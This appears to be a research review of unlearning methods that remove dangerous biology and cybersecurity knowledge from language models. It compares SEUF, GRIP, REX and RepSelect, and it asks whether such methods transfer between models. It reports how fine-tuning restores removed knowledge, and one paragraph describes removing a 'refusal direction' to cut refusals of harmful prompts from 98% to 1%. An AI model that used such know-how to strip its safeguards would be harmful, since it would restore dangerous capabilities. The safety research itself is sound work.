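In *SEUF*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to unlearn dangerous knowledge inside the experts a model already had. They first found that ordinary unlearning methods did unusually severe damage to mixture-of-experts models. During unlearning, the routers began sending text from the forget set to different experts, so the training damaged experts that had little to do with the subject and left the original ones largely unchanged. This happened even with the routers frozen, because changes in earlier layers altered the vectors that reached them.

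SEUF (Selected-Expert Unlearning Framework) prevents this shift in three steps:

1. Run part of the forget set through the model and average the weight *g* that each expert receives.
2. Choose the expert with the highest average in the whole model.
3. Apply an existing unlearning method to that expert and its router only, with an added loss that keeps the router choosing it.

This changes 0.06% of the model's weights. In Qwen1.5-MoE, RMU alone lowered the WMDP score from 41.9% to 26.1%, but it also lowered the MMLU score from 59.8% to 35.6%. With SEUF, the WMDP score fell to 25.4% and the MMLU score to 53.5%. Unlearning more experts did more damage. In versions of DeepSeek-V2-Lite with WMDP scores near chance, unlearning one expert left an MMLU score of 51.0%, while unlearning six experts in different layers left 25.7%.

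In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, applying RMU to a randomly chosen expert lowered the WMDP score to 27.2%, slightly below the 28.6% reached with SEUF, but it also lowered the MMLU score a little more. A single expert is unlikely to have held all the knowledge that WMDP tests, so disrupting the vectors that later layers receive may be enough to lower the score. The random choice did much worse in Qwen1.5-MoE, so the importance of choosing the right expert seems to vary between models.

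In *GRIP*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowledge survived in experts that the router had stopped using. When they bypassed the changed routing, WMDP accuracy rose from 26% to 37% after ordinary unlearning and from 25% to 33% after SEUF, so some of the knowledge that SEUF seemed to remove was still in the model. Their own method, also called GRIP, keeps the routing of harmless text almost fixed but lets unlearning change every expert. With GRIP, accuracy rose only from 24% to 27%.

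### Moving a subject into new experts

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, introduced REX, short for Relocating into Removable Experts. They used WMDP's biology or cybersecurity texts as the dangerous material and educational web pages as the general material. The method has seven steps:

1. Count how often the router chooses each expert on dangerous text and on general text. In every layer, select the eight experts with the largest difference. A count on dangerous text alone would tend to pick experts that are busy on everything.
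2. Copy these experts and their router rows.
3. Weaken the originals by scaling them to between 0.3 and 0.7 of their strength, depending on the model and subject. At full strength they would compete with the copies, while setting them to zero would badly damage general ability.
4. Train on both kinds of text. Dangerous text can update only the copies, and general text only the original experts. On general text, the router cannot choose the copies at all. The attention heads and shared experts stay frozen.
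5. During the same training, penalize the router for sending text to the wrong group.
6. Delete the copies and their router rows.
7. Use RMU to clean up what is left, changing experts in three early layers.

The fourth step resembles SGTM, but SGTM confines knowledge of a subject while the model first learns it. In REX, the original experts already contain that knowledge. They receive no further training on dangerous text, so the knowledge should fade as they adapt to general text.

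The fifth step uses two penalties. If *z* is the share of routing weight that goes to the copies, the first penalty is proportional to

max(0, 0.75 − z) on dangerous text and max(0, z − 0.02) on general text.

The values here are for Qwen3.5. When half of the weight for dangerous text goes to the copies, the penalty is proportional to 0.25, and it disappears once the share reaches 0.75. The second penalty applies only to general text and keeps every copy's score at least 0.1 below the lowest score among the chosen original experts. Without it, a copy could still run on general text with a very small weight.

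In the three models tested, this training raised the copies' share of the routing weight on biology text from 17–27% to 65–76%. On cybersecurity text, it rose from 15–22% to only 35–47%, probably because the researchers had far less text to train on.

The term "relocating" fits some of these experiments only loosely. In four of the six combinations of model and subject, including biology in Qwen3.5, the researchers kept the copies fixed during this training, so the copies held only what they had inherited from the originals. Training changed which experts handled dangerous text and let the originals' knowledge fade, but it moved nothing new into the copies.

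### How much did the new experts hold?

The main result for Qwen3.5 compares the cleaned-up model with and without the new experts. Removing them lowered its score on WMDP's biology questions by 48.4 points, from 80.8% to 32.4%, but lowered its MMLU score by only 2.9 points. The final MMLU score was 5.2 points below the original model's, because weakening and retraining the experts had already done some damage.

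The table shows how much deletion and clean-up each contributed. "Clean-up alone" means applying the same RMU procedure to the original model.

| Model and subject | Original WMDP score | After deletion | After deletion and clean-up | Clean-up alone | MMLU, original → final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 62.9% | 32.4% | 41.6% | 82.4% → 77.2% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% | 33.3% | 85.0% → 81.0% |
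| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% | 48.5% | 74.3% → 68.7% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 43.2% | 28.2% | 31.8% | 82.4% → 80.7% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9% | 45.1% | 26.3% | 30.9% | 85.0% → 84.1% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8% | 48.1% | 29.4% | 30.9% | 74.3% → 71.9% |

Deleting the new experts left each model with 56–90% of its original margin over guessing, so most of the measured knowledge was still outside them. The clean-up then lowered the scores to 26–34%. The clean-up alone came within 5 points of the full method for cybersecurity and within 15 points for biology.

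Jin and colleagues argue that the new experts store the dangerous knowledge, because adding them back to the cleaned-up Qwen3.5 raises its biology score from 32.4% to 80.8%. But before the clean-up, the same model scored 62.9% without them. RMU scrambles activity in a few early layers, and the new experts in those layers may let biology text bypass the scrambling. Later layers could then use knowledge that RMU left intact. The 48.4-point gain therefore probably overstates how much knowledge the new experts store.

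As a control, the researchers deleted the same number of randomly chosen original experts from Intern-S2. This left its biology score at 78.9%, compared with 64.3% after they deleted the new experts, so having fewer experts does not fully explain the loss. The control is not very strict, though, because the randomly chosen experts process much less of the biology text than the new ones.

In another test on Intern-S2, the researchers left out parts of the training. When they kept only the rule that dangerous text can't update the original experts, the model scored 68.4% after deletion. Also blocking the new experts on general text and adding the router penalties lowered the score to 64.3%. The rule keeps new dangerous knowledge out of the original experts but doesn't erase the dangerous knowledge already in them, and the additional steps erased only a little of it.

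Losses were larger in subjects related to the removed one than the small overall drops in MMLU suggest. After REX removed biology, scores on the exam's ten biology and health subjects fell by 20 to 22 points in all three models, while scores on the other subjects fell by 1 to 3. After it removed cybersecurity, scores on the four computer science subjects fell by 15 to 23 points. Gemma 4's score on mathematical word problems also fell from 71.4% to 53.6%, though later fine-tuning reversed nearly all of that loss.

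### Fine-tuning before and after deletion

Fine-tuning before release can undo unlearning, so Jin and colleagues put the new experts back into the cleaned-up model, fine-tuned it on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, and deleted the new experts again. This is meant to make text related to the dangerous subject mostly update experts that the developer will delete.

After REX, fine-tuning raised Qwen3.5's biology score from 32.4% to 42.8%. Of the nine other unlearning methods tested, RMU had lowered that score the most without wrecking the model's general ability, but the same fine-tuning raised it from 44.1% to 78.3%. For cybersecurity, the score fell from 28.2% to 27.3% with REX and rose from 27.5% to 40.6% with RMU. Excluding methods that had wrecked a model, REX had the lowest final score in all six combinations of model and subject, but its lead ranged from 1.5 points for cybersecurity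 in Gemma 4 to 33 for biology in Qwen3.5. Fine-tuning also undid more of REX's effect on biology in Intern-S2, where the score rose from 29.6% to 55.0%.

These figures apply only to a developer who keeps the new experts during fine-tuning. Someone who downloads the released model does not have them. When the researchers deleted the new experts before fine-tuning, the scores rose much further, especially for biology.

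| Model and subject | Clean-up alone, then fine-tuned | New experts deleted before fine-tuning | New experts deleted after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 78.8% | 63.0% | 42.8% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 81.0% | 64.6% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 71.5% | 55.7% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 43.5% | 35.9% | 27.3% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 44.7% | 35.9% | 29.8% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 37.6% | 35.7% | 34.0% |

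For biology in Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the scores in the middle column almost exactly match those after deletion but before clean-up, which were 62.9% and 64.3%. Fine-tuning seems to have reversed the further drop from clean-up, but not the loss of about 20 points from deletion.

This may also explain why it helps to keep the new experts during fine-tuning. If biology text passes through them instead of the scrambled experts, fine-tuning repairs the scrambled experts less, and the model is still scrambled when the developer deletes the new ones. A user could then repair the released model by fine-tuning it again, so the 42.8% score might rise toward 63%, but the researchers did not report that test.

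*Safin-1.5* (2026), by the same laboratory's Safin Team, reports a similar pattern in another 35-billion-parameter model, where the team used one set of 16 new experts per layer for both subjects. The biology score fell from 82.6% to 36.2%. After fine-tuning, it was 40.8% if the team had kept the new experts until the end and 64.0% if they had deleted them first. The released version scored 43.7% after a round of safety training on the full model. One set of experts can therefore serve two subjects, and the partial protection can survive more than one kind of training.

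### What the tests leave open

The removal would hold up less well against a determined user than these results suggest, because Jin and colleagues took life-science material out of the fine-tuning data. Their experiments therefore show how much biology knowledge returns by accident. A relearning test would train the released model on biology text, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their filtered models. Jin and colleagues also had no version of their models trained without the dangerous text, so they could not tell how much of the remaining score came from ordinary reasoning about exam questions.

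The cleaned-up models scored only 29.6–33.6% on the multiple-choice biology questions, well below the 46% that comes from always picking the longest answer. Scores that low suggest that the models' ability to answer was disrupted more than their knowledge was removed, which is consistent with how easily fine-tuning reversed much of the drop. A model that scores low on cybersecurity may also retain much of the skill.

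It is also unclear how REX compares with methods designed for existing experts, because the nine alternatives did not include SEUF or GRIP. REX needs more training than SEUF but gives the developer a second version of the model that keeps the dangerous knowledge for approved users. GRAM does this too, but it requires starting pretraining again.

REX has no counterpart for dense models, in which every token uses every MLP neuron. A developer could add a removable block beside each existing MLP, but a dense model has no router to send biology text to the new block instead of the old one. The old block would continue to process that text, so its biology knowledge would be less likely to fade.

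## Will a method that works on one model work on another?

REX lowered biology and cybersecurity scores in all three models its developers tried. How much of that work a developer would have to redo for a fourth model depends on what they hope to carry over. It could be a list of neurons or layers to change, a procedure for finding or creating the right place in any model, or just an expectation, such as that virology will be easier to separate than programming.

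A map carries over if changing the parts it lists works better in the new model than changing an equal number of random parts. A procedure carries over if it works on new models when followed as written, including its rule for choosing settings. An expectation carries over if the same kinds of knowledge are easy or hard to remove in models that differ in size, design and training data, even if each model needs its own map.

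A detailed map of where knowledge is stored can carry over only between closely related models. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change what the network computes, so a neuron's number has no meaning outside its own network. If two models are trained from different random starts, there is no reason to expect neuron 500 of layer 7 to hold the same knowledge in both. Researchers do find matching neurons in such models, but they find them by comparing activity. Between unrelated models, a map can give only a rough position, such as the MLP blocks a quarter of the way through. A model and its later versions share the same numbering, so a detailed map of one might still work on the next.

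### Does a map survive further training?

*Navigating by Old Maps* tests this by fine-tuning Mistral-7B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 while repeatedly mapping the circuit for a task. A circuit here is the set of weight matrices, and connections between them, that affect the model's answers most. The paper measures how far a circuit has moved by

circuit distance = Σ |I_after − I_before|,

where *I* is the effect of disturbing one connection and the sum covers all connections. It also measures circuit stability, which is the rank correlation between circuits found with two random fifths of the task's data. A stability of 1 means that both samples rank the connections in the same order.

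The table gives results for two skills and two collections of facts in Mistral-7B. The units of distance are arbitrary.

| Task | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP | Stability, attention | Stability, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a repeated sequence | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Facts, FEVER collection | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Facts, zsRE collection | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

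Circuits for facts moved less than circuits for skills, especially in the MLP blocks. Circuits also moved when the model had little left to learn. Fine-tuning Mistral only on pronoun questions it already answered correctly gave an attention distance of 0.80, compared with 0.89 for the full set. Some of this movement may be noise in the mapping, since a stability of 0.59 means two samples of the same task give quite different maps of the same model.

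The researchers tested whether an old map is still useful by fine-tuning only the components it listed, freezing the rest, and comparing the result with fine-tuning an equal number of random components. For arithmetic, the map gave no clear advantage. A map made after a trial run of the same fine-tuning worked much better, which supports the explanation that the original was out of date. However, this approach requires training the model twice.

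The researchers also used maps for unlearning while trying to preserve the model's score on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The biology questions come from WMDP.

| Components changed | Biology score | OpenBookQA score | Repeated-sequence score | OpenBookQA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.5% | 46.7% | 12.7% | 32.4% |
| Random | 28.4% | 44.1% | 4.8% | 35.9% |
| Mapped | 26.4% | 45.7% | 4.5% | 36.7% |

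The map helped a little with biology. Using it lowered the biology score by 2 points more than choosing at random did, and preserved 1.6 points more on OpenBookQA. For the repeated-sequence skill, the differences were under 1 point. *Navigating by Old Maps* concludes that maps seem to work in unlearning research mainly because that research concentrates on facts, which stay in the same place in the network. If so, a map of the ability to break into computers may go out of date sooner than a map of virology. But the advantage for biology was small, and without a relearning test we can't tell whether the map made unlearning last longer.

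An earlier study found that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, hardly changes the places a model uses for facts. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with their post-trained versions. The researchers gave each model pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied the vector at one layer and token from the true statement's run into the false one's, and measured how far the model's answer shifted from "FALSE" toward "TRUE". Repeating this across layers and tokens gave a grid of effects for each model. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the grids before and after post-training had correlations of 0.98 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements, one of them drawn from the post-training data.

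The correlations are this high partly because the grid is coarse. Du and colleagues set every effect in the lower half of the range to zero, and a fact could move between neurons in the same layer without changing the grid. The two studies are therefore compatible. A map of which layers hold factual knowledge probably remains accurate after post-training, while a map of individual components may not.

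Du and colleagues also copied vectors between the two versions of the model. Vectors from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained one, but vectors from the post-trained model often failed in the base model, so post-training seems to add new representations of facts while keeping the old ones usable. Du and colleagues suggest that developers could carry edits from a base model to its post-trained version. But removing knowledge using a map of the base model could miss any representations that post-training added.

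Refusal was much less stable. Researchers can find a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average activity on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. The final version of Llama refused 98% of harmful prompts. Removing its own refusal direction lowered this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction only lowered it to 95%. Removing the direction from an intermediate version, taken after one stage of post-training, lowered it to 36%. In contrast, a direction that separates true statements from false ones worked about as well when it came from the base model as when it came from the final one.

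### Do different families use the same layers?

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, used a variant of ROME to edit facts at every layer of three models. They found that editing at one fixed layer, which they called a golden layer, often worked nearly as well as choosing the best layer for each fact. The table shows which layer was best for each of five collections of facts. It also gives the success of edits on one collection, zsRE, at three random layers and at a layer chosen by the researchers' method. Success is the share of the new answer's tokens that the edited model gets right.

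| Model | Number of layers | Best layer, by collection | Success, random layers | Success, chosen layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 15, 17, 18, 19, 19 | 85.4% | 98.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 4, 10, 12, 13, 19 | 95.8% | 96.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 13, 13, 18, 19, 35 | 82.0% | 95.4% |

Datta and colleagues conclude that the golden layer depends on the model and hardly on the data. That fits GPT-2 XL well. In the other two models the best layer varied a lot, though often with little effect on success. On one collection, Gemma scored 99.4% at layer 8 and 100% at layer 35. The best layer also depends on the measure. For zsRE facts in Gemma, it was layer 18 for the original wording and layer 40 for reworded questions. The best layer in one model is therefore a poor guide to the best layer in another, even when both have 48 layers.

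Model families may also differ in which components they use to recall facts. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran causal tracing on 17 models. In most GPT and Llama models, the early MLP blocks had the largest effects on factual recall. In Qwen 2.5 models, early attention heads also had large effects. DeepSeek built some of its smaller models by further training Qwen or Llama models, and these mostly resembled the models they came from. This suggests that a map of these components is more likely to carry over between models with a common ancestor than between models that share only a brand.

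The contrast between families is less clear than it first appears. GPT-2 Large relied noticeably on early attention, unlike its relatives. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, Choe and colleagues tested the layers where tracing effects were most concentrated. Blocking attention in those layers reduced the effect by 8%, while blocking the MLPs reduced it by 84%. But they argue that information can bypass a blocked attention layer, and a stricter test did show a substantial role for early attention, so both components evidently matter. RepSelect changes only MLP blocks and still worked on the later Qwen 3.5, so attention's role in recall need not prevent removal through the MLP blocks.

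A position given as a fraction of a model's depth may carry over to other models better than a layer number. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) suppress knowledge without changing any weights, so anyone who has the weights could run the model without the suppression. When a question resembles the forbidden material, their method turns the model's activity away from that topic at one layer. They placed this layer a quarter of the way through each Llama model (layer 4 of 16, 7 of 28 or 8 of 32). The same rule worked on Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, although forgetting was weaker on Qwen. A layer chosen this way is a good place to interrupt recall, but the knowledge may be stored elsewhere.

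### How much retuning does a procedure need?

RMU is the most widely copied unlearning procedure, and researchers rarely use it on a new model without retuning it. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses the published RMU weights for Zephyr but searches for new settings for Llama 3. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) tries layers 6, 11 and 16 of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to find the best one. The settings chosen in *CRISP* (2025) show how much they can differ between models. Here α is the weight on the retain set, and *c* sets how far RMU pushes the model's activity.

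| Model | Subject | α | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Biology | 30 | 1,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Cybersecurity | 50 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biology | 5 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Cybersecurity | 1,000 | 100 |

In Llama, the best α for one subject was 200 times the best α for the other. Very different settings can sometimes work about equally well, so borrowed settings might still work. But given this gap, the claim that "RMU works on Llama" is incomplete without the settings and how the researchers chose them. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) notes that the rule for choosing settings can change which unlearning method performs best.

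The procedures also differ in how widely researchers have tried them.

| Procedure | Models | Targets | What researchers adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Many, from under 1 to 35 billion parameters | Biology, cybersecurity, invented facts and others | α, *c*, learning rate, sometimes the layer |
| RepSelect | Three families, 8 to 16 billion | Three kinds of knowledge, two tendencies | Strength of the update, training of the temporary add-on |
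| Steering by Turani and colleagues | Three families, 0.8 to 8 billion | Mainly invented authors | Strength of the steering |
| GRAM | One design, 50 million to 5 billion | Virology at every size, three more subjects at one size | Module width in one experiment |
| REX | Three mixture-of-experts models | Biology, cybersecurity | How far to weaken the original experts, whether to train the copies |

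RepSelect has the best record across different targets, but Sondej and colleagues retuned it, and every method they compared it with, for each combination of model and target. Each time, they ran 30 trials and kept the settings that gave the lowest score after retraining. Their results therefore show that a developer who can repeat this search is likely to find settings that work, but not that one set of settings works everywhere. RepSelect has few settings to get wrong. For instance, the number of directions it weakens could vary from 128 to 1,024 without much effect.

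Fifteen successes in 15 combinations are also limited evidence that the method will work on other models, because the combinations include only three models. A procedure that works on just 37% of all models would still work on all three models in a random sample about 5% of the time (0.37³), so three successes out of three cannot confidently rule out a failure rate of more than half. Researchers also tend to pick popular models of similar design, which makes success on an unusual model harder to predict.

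### Is knowledge a different target from toxicity?

A procedure that removes dangerous knowledge may do little to remove other unwanted things, such as toxic language. Atil and colleagues tested both targets on four models. For knowledge, they modified RMU to compare only the directions of vectors, not their lengths, and to adjust α automatically during training. The same objective reduced toxic output by only 2–3%.

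They therefore designed another objective for toxicity, which minimizes

L_forget = Σ (hᵢ · dᵢ)²,

where *h*ᵢ is the vector for the last token at layer *i*, and *d*ᵢ is the direction that a probe at that layer uses to detect toxicity. The loss is zero when the two are at right angles in every chosen layer. With nine layers spread through the model, this reduced toxicity by 6–24%. In Llama, targeting only one or two layers had almost no effect, as one would expect if each layer represents toxicity differently.

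The table shows the researchers' combined score for forgetting and general ability. Higher is better, and an unmodified model already scores about 0.3 or more. "Adaptive RMU" is an existing variant that sets *c* automatically.

| Model | Knowledge: untouched | RMU | Adaptive RMU | New method | Toxicity: untouched | RMU | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
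| Mistral | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo 3 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

A score of zero means the model's MMLU score fell to the level of guessing. The new method for removing knowledge was the best of the three on Mistral, Qwen and Olmo, but it scored zero on Llama. Adaptive RMU was best on Llama but scored zero on Mistral. Nobody could have predicted either failure from the results on the other three models. Tuning α automatically did not prevent Llama's collapse, although it produced very different values for different models, such as 78 for Mistral and 0.41 for Olmo in the toxicity experiments.

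Atil and colleagues conclude that each kind of unlearning needs its own objective. Their toxicity objective clearly works better for toxicity than the knowledge objective does, but the two differ in layers, target directions and training text, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. RMU also had weak results for knowledge, which makes its failure on toxicity weaker evidence for their conclusion.

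Sondej and colleagues had more success using one procedure, RepSelect, on both kinds of target. In Llama, older methods affected responses about animal abuse more than knowledge of biology, but retraining fully reversed that effect. With RepSelect, the probability of correct biology answers was still 77% lower after retraining, while the probability of responses about animal abuse was only about 13% lower. These are probabilities per token, so even a 13% reduction makes a 50-token response about a thousand times less likely (0.87^50 ≈ 0.001).

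RepSelect's temporary add-on made little difference for WMDP, but without it, 14–66% of the benefit disappeared for sycophancy, animal abuse and facts about famous people. Facts about famous people are knowledge too, so whether a target is knowledge or behavior only partly predicts what a procedure will need. The evidence supports expecting factual knowledge to stay in roughly the same layers during post-training, but not expecting it to be easy to remove from every model.

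### A test before relying on a transferred method

A developer can check a borrowed method on a new model by combining controls that these studies mostly used separately:

1. Fix the method, its settings and the largest acceptable damage before touching the new model. Convert layer numbers to fractions of depth, so that layer 8 of 32 becomes layer 12 of 48.
2. Divide the dangerous material into three parts, for unlearning, retraining and testing. Choose independent facts, as Deeb and Roger did.
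3. Apply the method with the borrowed settings and stop at the damage limit, as Sondej and colleagues did. Measure closely related harmless subjects separately.
4. Make two more versions of the new model within the same limit. In one, apply the method to an equal number of random weights or directions. In the other, retune the method from scratch, without using the test facts.
5. Retrain all three versions, and an untouched copy of the model, on the retraining facts. Also retrain fresh copies of each on harmless text from the same field. Record the highest score each version reaches on the test facts.
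6. Repeat with several random seeds and for each dangerous subject. Run the test again after any later training of the model.

Suppose that after retraining, the untouched copy scores 64% on the test facts, the borrowed version 60%, the random version 61% and the retuned version 35%. The borrowed map or settings have failed, since they did about as well as a random choice, but the procedure works on this model once retuned. If the retuned version had also returned to about 60%, the procedure itself would have failed. If several different procedures fail in this way on the same subject, the developer should also stop expecting the subject to be separable in this model.

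The transfer has failed if retraining brings the borrowed version's score back to that of the untouched copy, within the variation between seeds, even if the score was low before retraining. It has also failed if the borrowed version does no better than the random one, or if the method can lower the score only by exceeding the damage limit. A failure on one dangerous subject rules out using the method for that subject, however well it does on the others.
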